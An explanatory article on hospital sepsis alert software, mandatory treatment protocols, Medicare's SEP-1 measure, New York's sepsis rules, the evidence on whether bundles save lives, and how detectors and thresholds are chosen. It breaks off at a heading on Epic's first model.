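# Sepsis alerts in hospitals: mandatory protocols, physician override and clinical autonomy

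## Sepsis, the alert, and the decision it asks for

Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by the body's response to infection. About 1.7 million adults in the United States develop it each year, according to a federal figure cited in UKNow's *New emergency department screening helps UK HealthCare identify sepsis sooner* (2026). Many hospitals run software that scans patient records and sends staff a sepsis alert when a rule or statistical model indicates that a patient may have sepsis. Some hospitals attach a mandatory protocol, which requires staff to take set steps once the alert fires. Others let clinicians decide how to respond, but often require a reason from those who decline. An override is a clinician's decision not to do what the alert or protocol recommends.

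Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, described one such override in *AI enters the exam room* (Scientific American, February 2026). While he was helping out in the emergency department, an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. As he listened to the ambulance report, the hospital's electronic system flagged her for sepsis. The charge nurse, who directs the other nurses on a shift, told him to take the woman to a room at once, measure her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart examined her and found a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and he warned that a large volume of fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway because of the alert, but Hart refused. A physician who had overheard the argument ordered dopamine, a drug that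 raises blood pressure without adding volume.

That is Hart's account. A hospital spokesperson told the magazine that they could not comment on a specific case, and that the hospital views AI as a tool that "supports, not supersedes, the expertise and judgment of our care teams." Euronews' *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025), an earlier article on what appears to be the same episode, reports that the physician's intervention led to a slow infusion of fluids and does not mention dopamine. Depending on the version, the woman received the protocol's treatment more slowly or received a different drug, one that the Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) rank below norepinephrine for septic shock. Neither version includes her final diagnosis or how she fared, so the case cannot establish that the refusal saved her.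 The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* (2026) lists the alert's developer as unknown and gives no date for the event.

### Diagnosing and treating sepsis

Treatment begins with antibiotics for the infection and intravenous fluids to restore circulation, followed by drugs that raise blood pressure if it stays low. Hospitals usually group the first steps into a bundle, a fixed list of tests and treatments to complete within set times. Medicare uses its SEP-1 measure to check whether hospitals completed every applicable part.

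The case for fast treatment is strongest in septic shock, the form of sepsis in which the circulation fails and the risk of death is higher. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), the current international guideline, combined 44 observational studies with two randomised trials of antibiotic timing. Patients who got antibiotics sooner died less often, but the confidence intervals were wide enough to include no difference, and neither trial found a benefit. The trials mostly enrolled patients without shock, and the gap between their early and late groups was well under three hours, so they provide little evidence about long delays in the sickest patients. The panel rated the certainty of all this evidence as very low, but still made a strong recommendation for giving antibiotics within an hour in septic shock, because so many of these patients die.

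Rushed treatment can also cause harm. Between 10% and 30% of patients whom clinicians first treat for sepsis turn out to have something other than a bacterial infection. Those patients face the risks of antibiotics without benefiting from them, and unnecessary use promotes antibiotic resistance.

No laboratory test can establish on its own whether a patient has sepsis. Prescott and colleagues advise against ruling it in or out on any single test, and blood cultures are positive in only about 10–20% of patients who have it. A clinician has to judge whether there is an infection, whether an organ is newly failing, and whether the infection is the reason. Rhee, Kadri and colleagues (2016), in *Diagnosing sepsis is subjective and highly variable*, asked 94 physicians, most of them intensive-care specialists, to diagnose the same five written cases, each of which included the whole hospital course.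 Agreement was 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and 0.11 when a deliberately obvious case of septic shock was excluded. For a patient with suspected pneumonia, heart failure and shock, 34% of the physicians chose septic shock and 30% chose "none of the above". Physicians who felt strongly confident in applying the definitions agreed no better than the rest.

Only about one in six of the physicians whom Rhee and colleagues contacted completed the survey, which used an older set of categories. But clinicians must still make the same judgements about infection and cause under the newer definition. Even organ failure, which clinicians can score with points, is not clear-cut. *SOFA*, the standard organ-failure score, was recently updated, and *Impact of the updated SOFA-2 score on sepsis diagnosis and prognosis* found that the old and new versions mostly agree, but each identifies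 some seriously ill patients whom the other misses.

The right response to a sepsis alert can also change over a few hours. In *Diagnostic Errors in Sepsis*, Kwok, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe diagnosis as a process that clinicians repeat, since some patients arrive with a simple infection and deteriorate later. A clinician who correctly dismisses an alert at nine in the morning may therefore need to act on another for the same patient at noon. Their review of 26 studies found reported error rates in adults from 0.6% to 86.2%, depending on what the researchers counted as an error.

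Prescott and colleagues deal with the uncertainty by grading it. For patients without shock, the grade sets the pace of antibiotic treatment:

| Grade | What the clinician concludes | Antibiotics, if there is no shock |
|---|---|---|
| Definite | History, examination and tests confirm sepsis; another diagnosis is very unlikely | Immediately, ideally within 1 hour |
| Probable | Sepsis is the most likely diagnosis | Immediately, ideally within 1 hour |
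| Possible | Sepsis is possible, but another diagnosis is also likely | Investigate rapidly; treat within 3 hours of first suspicion if concern persists |
| Unlikely | The findings do not fit sepsis, or another diagnosis is more likely | Hold off and keep monitoring closely |

When the patient is in shock, the one-hour advice also covers possible cases. The grades depend on history, examination and testing, which an alert that fires before anyone has examined the patient cannot supply, though it can prompt someone to assess the patient. In fairness to the charge nurse in Nevada, the guideline recommends immediate treatment for a patient with very low blood pressure and a suspected infection.

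### From data to record

Sepsis alert software calculates a score from vital signs, laboratory results and whatever else staff have entered in the patient's record. The record is always incomplete. Ziad Obermeyer, who studies medical algorithms at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out to Scientific American that it leaves out things clinicians notice, such as how a patient walks or answers questions. If the score exceeds the hospital's threshold, the software sends an alert. Nobody at the bedside decides how the software calculates the score or where the hospital sets the threshold. Only the people who choose and configure the system can reject a poor scoring method or a badly placed threshold, perhaps months before the patient arrives.

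Clinicians can first decline when they receive the message. *Leading the Way in Sepsis Prevention* (2026), from St. Luke's University Health Network in Pennsylvania, explains that the network sends it to both the nurse and the "provider", the physician or other clinician in charge of treatment. A soft stop interrupts clinicians' work but lets them dismiss the message, sometimes only after giving a reason. A hard stop blocks further action until the clinician complies or someone else approves.

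The next step is the required action, which a nurse can object to or refuse and a physician can replace with a different order. A standing order, which the hospital approves in advance, lets nurses start tests or treatment without a new order from a physician. This saves time, but it also means that treatment may begin before a physician has had the chance to say no. In the last step, the system's audit log automatically records who saw, opened or dismissed what, and when, whether or not the clinician adds an explanation.

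Hart said no to the required action. He describes no hard stop in the software; the compulsion came from the protocol and from a colleague with authority over the shift. An alert may be mandatory in practice even if anyone can dismiss it with a click.

How often a clinician ought to say no depends on how often the alert is wrong, and three measures describe that. Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom the alert flags. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom it leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have sepsis, which is what a nurse looking at an alert most wants to know. It depends heavily on how common sepsis is among the patients screened:

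positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Prescott and colleagues cite a study of some 221,000 ambulance records that tested NEWS2, a points score built from vital signs. The score's sensitivity was 73.1%, its specificity 81.6% and its positive predictive value 6.5%. Those figures imply that about 1.7% of the patients had sepsis, or about 172 in every 10,000. The score would flag 126 of those 172 and miss 46. It would also flag about 1,808 of the 9,828 patients without sepsis, or 14 false alarms for every true one. If the score had the same sensitivity and specificity in a group where 20% had sepsis, about half of its alerts would be right.

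Elven Mitchell, an intensive-care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, told Scientific American that he estimates about half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. He said policy still requires bedside staff to evaluate every one, which takes them away from patients they already know to be at high risk. Kaiser replied that its tools support clinicians, that care teams make the decisions, and that it tests and monitors the systems.

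### The detector, the protocol and the rule that ties them

Arguments about sepsis alerts often fail to distinguish three things that a hospital can change separately. The detector is the software that produces the score and sends the alert. The treatment protocol is the list of steps for treating a patient with sepsis. The third is the rule that requires staff to begin the protocol when the detector sends an alert.

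The alert in Hart's case may well have been right, although the magazine tells the story alongside complaints about the accuracy of a widely used model from the records company Epic. If the woman did have sepsis, a perfect detector would have flagged her too, the charge nurse would have given the same instruction, and Hart would have had the same objection.

Hart had a serious medical argument for objecting to the protocol's fluids. Prescott and colleagues suggest giving patients with septic shock or poor circulation from sepsis at least 30 millilitres per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, which is 2.1 litres for someone weighing 70 kilograms, but they add that clinicians should take the individual patient into account. The evidence conflicts for patients with failing kidneys. *Fluid management for sepsis-induced hypotension in patients with advanced chronic kidney disease*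 analysed 196 participants with advanced kidney disease, 45% of them on dialysis, from CLOVERS, a randomised trial of restricted against liberal fluids. By day 90, 21.7% of the restricted group had died before discharge home, against 39.4% of the liberal group. The researchers chose this subgroup after the trial, which had found no difference in deaths overall. Prescott and colleagues cite a retrospective study that found the opposite. Patients who did not receive the full 30 millilitres per kilogram within three hours had higher odds of dying in hospital, including those with end-stage kidney disease. Clinicians may have given less fluid to the patients they thought frailest, which would produce the same pattern, so the randomised comparison probably deserves more weight.

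The protocol could have made an exception for dialysis patients, or the hospital could have changed the rule to require an examination after an alert and before any treatment. Other hospitals describe something closer to the second approach. HCA Healthcare's detector, SPOT, sends alerts to clinicians' mobile devices, and staff assess the patient and begin treatment if they confirm sepsis, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The 2026 guideline suggests a "code sepsis", in which an alert brings a team to the bedside to work out the diagnosis and speed up treatment. A detector can also help staff apply a protocol to fewer patients. According to a nursing account published by the University of California, any emergency patient could once be subject to the laborious sepsis protocol, but an AI model now helps staff spare those at low risk.

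A hospital that ties the whole sepsis bundle to a single alert enforces some parts of it more firmly than the guideline supports. In the guideline, a strong recommendation means nearly all patients should get the treatment, while a conditional one means the right choice may vary with the patient or the setting. Conditional recommendations are therefore less likely to suit rigid performance metrics or enforcement. The recommendation on fluid volume is conditional. The recommendations to give antibiotics within an hour for probable or definite sepsis and to have standard procedures for treatment are strong, though both rest on very low certainty evidence. *Hour-1 Sepsis Bundle*, a review from August 2026, describes a move away from the universal one-hour timeline of 2018 towards separate timing for each treatment and more room for clinical judgement.

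Such a hospital limits clinical autonomy, which is a clinician's authority and practical freedom to decide a patient's care by their own judgement. Authority depends on the clinician's job. Hart could refuse to start the fluids, but a physician had to order something else. Practical freedom depends on the consequences of refusing. National Nurses United, the largest nursing union in the United States, has campaigned to protect nurses from discipline when they disregard automated advice, Euronews reported.

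A hospital has to decide when to require a response to a sepsis alert, and which response to require. If clinicians must examine the patient, each false alarm takes some minutes of their time. If they must give two litres of fluid, the treatment can injure someone, and many of the patients who receive it will not have sepsis. Leaving the response entirely to clinicians' judgement is also risky, because clinicians given the same patient and the full history often disagree about whether it is sepsis.

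## What outside rules require, and whether they save lives

Federal and state rules affect how hospitals respond to sepsis alerts. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, scores hospitals on SEP-1 and now pays them partly according to their scores. New York State has required its hospitals to have sepsis protocols since 2013. Neither rule requires alert software, but both set time limits for treatment in hours, so a hospital that notices sepsis late has less time left to meet them.

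### How SEP-1 scores a case

Scoring begins after the patient has left the hospital or died. SEP-1 covers adults whose discharge diagnoses include a code for sepsis, according to CMS's *Specifications Manual for National Hospital Inpatient Quality Measures*. Staff called abstractors read each chart, work out when the patient first met the criteria, and check whether each required step happened in time. SEP-1 is the only measure in the manual that people still score from charts, according to Quality Reporting Center's *Release of Specifications Manual for National Hospital Inpatient Quality Measures, Version 5.18* (2025).

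The measure still uses the term "severe sepsis", an older name for sepsis with organ dysfunction. To find when it began, the abstractor looks for three things within six hours of one another:

- a note or order showing that a clinician suspected an infection;
- at least two signs of inflammation throughout the body, such as a fever and a fast pulse;
- at least one sign of organ dysfunction, such as a creatinine above 2 mg/dL (a sign of failing kidneys), a low platelet count, or a blood lactate above 2 mmol/L.

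The clock starts when the last of the three appears or when a physician writes that the patient has severe sepsis. Septic shock has its own start time. A patient with severe sepsis meets the definition of septic shock if lactate reaches 4 mmol/L or if blood pressure stays low after fluids. A physician's note that the patient has septic shock can also be enough.

This clock depends on what is in the patient's chart, regardless of whether an alert fired or a physician dismissed it. The abstractors who score charts follow rules that might surprise the physician who wrote the notes. Quality Reporting Center's *Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock* (2025), a training session for abstractors, gives two examples. If a physician orders a federally approved blood test for detecting sepsis, the order counts as suspicion of infection, whatever the result. In the other example, a physician attributes a patient's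 raised lactate to a seizure but adds that the patient takes metformin, a diabetes drug that can also raise it. The abstractor still counts the lactate as organ dysfunction, because a seizure is an acute condition. A clinician can therefore have a reasonable explanation for an abnormal result and still face the deadline if the chart also meets the other two criteria.

The table lists the steps, with the matching advice from the 2026 guideline by Prescott and colleagues.

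| Step | SEP-1 deadline | Strength of the guideline's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Measure lactate | 3 hours from severe sepsis | Conditional, low certainty |
| Take blood cultures before antibiotics | 3 hours from severe sepsis | Strong, low certainty |
| Give broad-spectrum antibiotics | 3 hours from severe sepsis | Strong or conditional, depending on how likely sepsis is; very low certainty |
| Repeat lactate if the first was raised | 6 hours from severe sepsis | Conditional, low certainty |
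| Give 30 mL/kg of intravenous fluid for low blood pressure or septic shock | Start within 3 hours of either | Conditional, low certainty |
| Give drugs to raise blood pressure if it stays low after fluids | 6 hours from septic shock | Conditional, very low certainty |
| Reassess fluid status and circulation if blood pressure stays low or lactate was at least 4 | 6 hours from septic shock | A remark urging frequent reassessment, with no grade |

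A case passes only if the hospital completes every step that applied to the patient. A patient who got antibiotics in 20 minutes but missed a required repeat lactate test counts the same as one who got nothing. If five steps applied to every patient and a hospital completed each of them 95% of the time, with lapses falling at random, it would pass only 77% of its cases. To pass 95%, it would need to complete each step about 99% of the time. Few hospitals score 95 or above; Bean (2026), in *25 hospitals with the highest SEP-1 scores*, counted 25 in the year to June 2025.

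SEP-1 can lower a hospital's score for treating sepsis too slowly, but because it selects cases by discharge code, it also misses patients who were treated for sepsis and never had it. For example, it doesn't count a patient who sets off a false alarm, receives antibiotics and two litres of fluid, and goes home with a diagnosis of heart failure.

### The fluid rule, worked through for one patient

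For a 70-kilogram patient who has kidney failure and arrives with low blood pressure and a suspected infection, 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram comes to 2.1 litres. The hospital must order and start that volume between six hours before and three hours after the low blood pressure or the septic shock, whichever came first. The infusion can finish later, as long as the chart shows that it finished.

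A physician may order less than the required amount of fluid if the chart documents the decision. According to Quality Reporting Center's slides for the 2025 session, the chart must contain an order for the smaller amount, stated as a volume or per kilogram, and a single note or order must give both the amount and a reason for it. The slides list renal failure, heart failure, concern about fluid overload, and blood pressure that recovered on a smaller amount as acceptable reasons, but others can also qualify. In an earlier session, Quality Reporting Center's *Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock* (2024), the trainers accepted "Ordering 250 mL due to pneumonia", although pneumonia is an infection that can cause sepsis and not an obvious reason to hold back fluid. Abstractors check that the physician gave a reason but do not judge whether it was a good one.

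So for the patient with kidney failure, the physician could order 500 mL and type "500 mL due to renal failure" in the comment field. These are the results of that and some other choices, applying the trainers' rules to the same patient:

| What the chart contains | What the abstractor does |
|---|---|
| 1,900 mL ordered, no reason given | Accepts 1,900 mL, which is within 10% of the full volume |
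| 500 mL ordered, "due to renal failure" | Accepts 500 mL |
| 500 mL ordered, no reason anywhere | Expects 2,100 mL, so the case fails |
| 500 mL with a reason, then another 500 mL with a reason | Expects 1,000 mL in total |
| 500 mL with a reason, then a colleague's note within six hours setting the target at 30 mL/kg | Expects 2,100 mL |
| "0 mL ordered, concern with overload" | Expects 2,100 mL, so the case fails |
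| No fluids ordered because clinical evidence shows the patient would not respond to them | Removes the case from the measure |

The fourth row suits a cautious physician, who can give a little fluid, examine the patient and then decide whether to give more. The last two rows are harder to defend. Both physicians gave no fluid, and both may have been right, but one's wording excludes the case from the measure while the other's makes it fail. According to the trainers, zero is not an ordered volume, and it doesn't meet the requirement that fluid run faster than 125 mL an hour to count. The measure also excludes patients who refuse intravenous fluids or have an implanted pump that supports the heart.

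Only a physician, an advanced practice nurse or a physician assistant can write the exception. A bedside nurse who notices a dialysis catheter, as Adam Hart did in Nevada, has to persuade one of them to write it.

CMS revises these rules often, so the discharge date determines which wording applies. Version 5.17a, the source of the 2025 slides, covered 2025 discharges. Version 5.18a covers 2026 discharges, according to Quality Reporting Center's *Addendum Release of Specifications Manual for National Hospital Inpatient Quality Measures* (2025). CMS dropped an exclusion for COVID-19 from the 2026 rules. Version 5.19 makes further changes to the SEP-1 instructions, according to eCQI Resource Center's *National Hospital Inpatient Quality Measures updated Specifications Manual*. A hospital that copies the exception into its own software has to check it against each new manual.

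### From Medicare's payment to the physician's order

For its first decade, SEP-1 required hospitals only to report their data. Hospitals that failed to do so lost a quarter of their annual increase in Medicare payment rates, but a low score did not reduce their payments. According to the 2025 review *The Effect of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Management Bundle (SEP-1) Compliance*, by Ford, Morrison and colleagues, CMS announced in August 2023 that it would add the measure to its Hospital Value-Based Purchasing Program, which ties payment to performance. The change took effect with fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025.

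That program withholds 2% of each participating hospital's base operating payments and redistributes the whole sum according to the hospitals' scores. A hospital with $100 million in such payments contributes $2 million and may get back a larger or smaller amount. SEP-1 is one of many measures in the score, so only part of that amount depends on it.

CMS issued its hospital payment rule for fiscal 2027 on July 31, 2026. The summary, *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System and Long-Term Care Hospital Prospective* (2026), lists no change to SEP-1. The rule does give hospitals a second financial reason to care about sepsis, because a separate program that cuts payments to hospitals with too many readmissions will count patients who return within 30 days of a sepsis stay. Hospitals will receive confidential reports for two years, and the measure will affect payment from fiscal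 2030.

Under these rules, CMS pays or penalises hospitals, but it doesn't govern individual treatment orders. A physician who gives 500 mL of fluid to a patient with failing kidneys breaks no Medicare rule, even without a written reason. If abstractors score 200 of a hospital's cases, one failure lowers its result by half a percentage point. Clinicians who say that Medicare makes them give two litres are usually describing a requirement their own hospital created.

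Houston Methodist's *IP Providers*, a notice to the hospital system's clinicians, describes how a CMS rule was built into the sepsis order set, a prepared menu of tests and treatments. When a clinician orders fluids through the order set, the form prompts them to say whether the dose is 30 mL/kg, except for obese patients. If the answer is no, it prompts them for the reasons. According to the notice, this will meet the CMS requirement for documenting an exception.

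This is a fairly considerate design because the physician keeps the decision and the form records the wording the abstractor will need. It still makes the full volume easier to order than a smaller one, since only the smaller one brings up another question. Another hospital could leave out the "no" answer or tell its nurses to start the full volume as soon as an alert fires. That rule would be stricter than Medicare's and worse for patients with kidney failure. It might not improve the hospital's score, because a smaller volume with a reason also passes.

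A hospital may still have reasons to be strict. Staff in a busy emergency department can easily leave something undocumented, and a manager who has seen cases fail over a missing comment may decide that the full fluid volume is the safer default. That protects the hospital's compliance score, but some patients then get more fluid than they should.

### New York's regulations

New York adopted its rules after Rory Staunton, a 12-year-old, died of sepsis in 2012. An emergency department had sent him home before anyone recognised how ill he was. The regulations, which took effect in 2013, require hospitals to adopt protocols for recognising and treating severe sepsis and septic shock, submit them to the state health department, train staff to use them, and report data on their patients.

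Under SEP-1, Medicare checks what care the patient received, not whether the hospital had a protocol. New York requires each hospital to have a protocol, which must set out how staff will recognise sepsis. The hospital's clinicians write it, and they must define which patients it should exclude, such as those with certain clinical conditions. The state therefore leaves each hospital to decide whether to use one fluid volume for every patient.

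The deadlines also differ. Ford and colleagues note that New York's bundle allows six hours for the 30 mL/kg of fluid, twice as long as SEP-1. The state's reporting continues, and IPRO's *Data Dictionary*, the instructions for submitting the data, has updates scheduled through 2026. It includes a way for hospitals to attest that they had no cases. Hospitals in the state have to satisfy both systems, so in practice they must work to the shorter deadline and keep two sets of records.

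### Where the mandate and the guideline part

SEP-1's pass mark does not distinguish between the guideline's strong and conditional recommendations. Of the steps in the table above, the guideline strongly recommends only blood cultures and, for most patients, antibiotics. Most of the others are conditional recommendations, which the guideline panel considers less suitable for performance measures. By the panel's definition, a substantial proportion of patients would not want a conditionally recommended treatment.

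A "strong" recommendation can rest on weak evidence. The evidence behind the advice on antibiotic timing, for example, is of very low certainty. Limiting SEP-1 to steps that trials have proved would mean removing nearly everything in it.

The case for a fixed number is weakest for fluid volume. Nobody has run a prospective trial comparing starting volumes in sepsis, so Prescott and colleagues rely on observational studies. In one study of 612 American hospitals, patients who received a moderate amount, typically about 4 litres, died less often than those who received about 1.6 litres or about 6.1 litres. Physicians chose the volume after seeing each patient, however, so the sickest patients may have ended up in the lowest and highest groups.

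Other experts have read much the same evidence differently. The European Society of Intensive Care Medicine, which co-sponsored the 2026 guideline, has separate advice on fluids that suggests giving "up to 30 mL/kg" at first, while the 2026 guideline suggests "at least 30 mL/kg". Both are only suggestions, but SEP-1 scores hospitals as though 30 mL/kg were a minimum.

SEP-1's three-hour deadline for antibiotics is more lenient than the guideline for patients with probable or definite sepsis, who should ideally receive them within one hour. For possible sepsis without shock, the guideline also sets three hours, but only if concern persists after a quick investigation. SEP-1 applies the same deadline however uncertain the diagnosis is. A physician who reasonably waits for a scan and learns in the fourth hour that the patient has sepsis will therefore fail the measure, while one who treats everyone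 immediately will always meet the deadline.

Even so, the conflict between the guideline and SEP-1 is narrower than it can seem on the ward. Under the guideline, clinicians should consider the individual patient when they choose a fluid volume. SEP-1 allows this if they briefly document the decision, so a physician treating a patient with kidney failure can follow both.

### Do bundles save lives?

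Much of the enthusiasm for sepsis protocols goes back to a single trial. In 2001 Emanuel Rivers and colleagues reported on 263 patients with severe sepsis or septic shock at a hospital in Detroit. For six hours, staff treated about half of them under a strict protocol, adjusting fluids, drugs and blood transfusions to meet targets measured partly through a catheter in a large vein. In that group 30.5% died in hospital, compared with 46.5% of those who received standard treatment, a difference that few intensive care treatments have matched.

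Three larger trials, published in 2014 and 2015, tested the Rivers protocol in a total of about 4,200 patients, and none found that it saved lives. They were ProCESS in the United States, ARISE mainly in Australia and New Zealand, and ProMISe in England. ProCESS is the most useful for a hospital considering mandatory protocols, because it compared the Rivers protocol with both a simpler protocol and treatment at the physician's discretion. After 60 days, 21.0% of patients on the Rivers protocol had died, compared with 18.2% on the simpler protocol and 18.9% of those whose physicians chose their treatment. The differences were small enough to be due to chance.

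Most patients in these trials had received antibiotics before they entered, and Prescott and colleagues point out that they had also received around 30 mL/kg of fluid on average. Because treatment had already started, the trials cannot show whether a hospital should push staff to start it early. They do show that once early treatment was under way, physicians using their own judgement did about as well as physicians following a protocol.

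Prescott and colleagues describe a smaller randomised trial that comes closer to testing a bundle. It included 872 emergency patients, and hospitals introduced a one-hour bundle. The bundle got antibiotics to patients 73 minutes sooner. The estimated risk of death was 19% lower, but the confidence interval ran from a 52% reduction to a 39% increase. The study was far too small to show whether faster treatment saved lives.

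The evidence on mandates is all observational, and the strongest evidence for them comes from New York. Jeremy Kahn and colleagues (2019) compared about a million sepsis admissions in New York and four other states, before and after New York's regulations. The share of patients who died in hospital within 30 days fell from 26.3% to 22.0% in New York, and from 22.0% to 19.1% in the other states, so most of New York's improvement would probably have happened anyway. After the researchers adjusted for patient and hospital characteristics and existing trends, New York's mortality in the tenth quarter after the regulations took effect was still 3.2 percentage points lower than expected.

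That is a large effect if the regulations caused it. The comparison with other states rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that sepsis care was improving everywhere. It does not rule out that New York had more room to improve because it started with the highest death rate, or that hospitals under scrutiny began to record milder cases as sepsis. It also cannot show which part of the regulations helped, and the training and attention may have mattered more than any deadline.

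The evidence that SEP-1 saves lives is weaker. Ford and colleagues searched for every study of the full bundle up to November 2024 and found 17, none of which was randomised or had a low risk of bias. They excluded New York's bundle because its fluid deadline is different. Twelve of the studies tested whether patients whose care complied with SEP-1 were more likely to survive. Five found a benefit in at least some patients, and seven did not. The other five studies compared hospitals before and after SEP-1 began, and only one found fewer deaths. That study covered a single hospital, which had started a wider sepsis improvement program at the same time, and it did not account for the existing trend.

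The favourable studies disagree about which patients benefit. One found that compliance was associated with fewer deaths only among patients in septic shock. Another, covering 12 hospitals, found a large benefit in patients without shock and none in those with it. The largest favourable study matched 245,740 Medicare patients and found that mortality was 5.7 percentage points lower when care complied. But a study of 252,599 Medicare patients, which adjusted for nurse staffing and other hospital characteristics, found no association between a hospital's compliance and its death rate. Well-run hospitals may have both higher compliance and fewer deaths, without the compliance itself preventing those deaths.

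The main difficulty is that simpler cases are easier to treat on time. A patient with a fever, a cough and low blood pressure gets antibiotics quickly. One who arrives confused, without a fever and with a failing heart gets them late, and is more likely to die regardless of treatment. In one study in the review, 11% of patients with compliant care died, against 18.4% of the rest, but after adjustment the difference could have been chance. In another, patients with compliant care died more often, 35.7% against 24.8%, presumably because staff moved faster for those who looked sickest. Adjustment removed that difference too. A 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open* examined this problem directly and found that patients whose care met SEP-1 had better survival, but the association disappeared after adjustment for how severe and complicated their illness was.

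The before-and-after studies avoid some of this because they compare whole populations of patients, regardless of who got prompt care. The two strongest covered 11 hospitals with 51,810 patients and 114 hospitals with 117,510. Neither found a change in mortality attributable to SEP-1. This is fairly good evidence that introducing the measure did not save large numbers of lives. It is weaker evidence about the treatments, since a hospital can start reporting a score without treating anyone much faster.

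### The argument over keeping it

CMS defended its 2023 decision by citing studies in which bundles built around antibiotics and fluids were associated with better outcomes. One source it cited, a 2019 systematic review, found lower mortality with such bundles, but Ford and colleagues point out that the benefit appeared regardless of antibiotic timing or fluid volume. If that is right, the review supports having a bundle but weakens the case for the specific timing and volume requirements that Medicare scores. A meta-analysis cited by Prescott and colleagues gives stronger support for organised effort. It combined 50 observational studies of hospital improvement programs and found that the odds of death were about a third lower with the programs. These programs usually included feedback and training as well as a list of steps. The guideline's panel concluded only that they may have small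 effects on mortality.

Sepsis Alliance (2025), a nonprofit that represents survivors and their families, supports SEP-1 on different grounds. SEP-1 is the only national standard that checks whether patients got timely treatment, and the organisation argues that the first hours shape everything afterwards. It wants CMS to keep SEP-1 and add measures of how hospitals organise sepsis care, of deaths and of readmissions. The argument has some force, because sepsis care was inconsistent before anyone measured it and a hospital cannot work out what to fix from its death rate alone.

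The Infectious Diseases Society of America, by contrast, asked CMS in 2020 to revise SEP-1 because it feared that the measure encouraged doctors to overdiagnose sepsis and so overuse antibiotics. By October 2023, it had joined five other professional bodies, including the American College of Emergency Physicians, in a paper recommending that CMS retire SEP-1 and judge hospitals by patient outcomes. After reviewing the studies, Ford and colleagues urged CMS to reconsider tying the measure to payment.

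Sepsis Alliance defends SEP-1 out of concern for the person with sepsis who waits five hours for antibiotics. The infectious-disease societies that object to it are also concerned about the person who gets antibiotics but never had sepsis, whom SEP-1 does not count. The published evidence on survival favours the critics, at least to the extent that nobody has shown that the measure works. But the evidence does not show that retiring SEP-1 would be harmless, and if hospitals treated sepsis more slowly without the deadlines, the sickest patients would be harmed.

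CMS has so far kept the process measure and added to it. Of the three additions that Sepsis Alliance supported, the agency's summary of the fiscal 2027 rule includes only the readmission measure. Judging hospitals by deaths instead would give clinicians more freedom, since abstractors would no longer check whether a patient received 500 mL or 2,100 mL. But a hospital's sepsis death rate would depend heavily on which patients it labels as septic. Physicians disagree about that diagnosis even when they have the whole record, and a hospital could lower its rate by applying the label to more people who were never very ill.

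## Choosing an algorithm and setting its threshold

A hospital that wants earlier warning of sepsis must choose a detector and set its threshold. Some detectors are fixed scores, which give points for abnormal vital signs and test results that a nurse can add up on paper. Others are trained models, statistical formulas that developers fit to the records of past patients.

### Fixed scores

SIRS (systemic inflammatory response syndrome) has four signs: an abnormal temperature, a pulse above 90, more than 20 breaths a minute, and an abnormal white blood cell count. Any two make a positive screen. Influenza or a broken hip can easily produce two, so SIRS flags many patients who don't have sepsis. qSOFA, the quick version of the SOFA organ-failure score, has three signs: at least 22 breaths a minute, a systolic blood pressure of 100 or less, and confusion or drowsiness. It also requires two,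 but low blood pressure and confusion often appear only when the patient is already very ill. NEWS2 gives up to three points for each of seven observations. In hospitals that use it, a score of five commonly triggers an urgent review and a score of seven an emergency one.

These scores can give different results for the same patient. Suppose a patient is alert, with a temperature of 38.5°C, a pulse of 112, 22 breaths a minute, a systolic pressure of 105 and an oxygen level of 95% without extra oxygen. SIRS is positive because the patient has at least three of its signs. NEWS2 is seven, which is high enough for an emergency review. qSOFA is only one, which is too low to trigger an alert.

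The 2026 guideline by Prescott and colleagues recommends NEWS, NEWS2, MEWS (a similar score) or SIRS over qSOFA for hospitals that screen with a single tool. Guideline Central (2026) lists this among the guideline's strong recommendations with the best supporting evidence. According to NEJM Clinician, the reason is qSOFA's lower sensitivity. The recommendation compares only fixed scores, so it doesn't help a hospital choose between NEWS2 and a trained model.

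### Models trained on patient records

Epic's first sepsis model, released in 2018, is a logistic regression, which multiplies each piece of data by a fixed weight and adds up the results. It is similar to NEWS2, except that the weights come from past patients' records and the inputs include things like medication orders. The second version, from 2022, combines many small decision trees, each of which reduces the error left by the earlier ones. Epic built it with 66 inputs chosen from 900 candidates, and a hospital can retrain it on its own patients. Both versions recalculate a score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. The score is not the percentage chance that a patient has sepsis.

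TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System from Johns Hopkins, draws on vital signs, laboratory results and clinical notes, and explains each alert to clinicians, according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (Hadweh, Niset and colleagues, 2025). *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (Al-Juhani, Desoky and colleagues, 2025) explains that COMPOSER, from the University of California San Diego, labels doubtful cases indeterminate and sends no alert for them. That should reduce false alarms, but a patient with unusual data may be exactly the one clinicians find hard to diagnose. A hospital considering such a model should ask what happens to the indeterminate patients, and whether the developer left them out when calculating sensitivity.

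Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model gets 1, and random guessing gets 0.5. AUROC covers every possible threshold, so a hospital can't use it to tell how many false alarms to expect. It can also drop when a model is used at a new hospital. Al-Juhani and colleagues cite one model, qSepsis, that scored 0.86 where its developers built it and 0.76 elsewhere.

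### Epic's first model in practice

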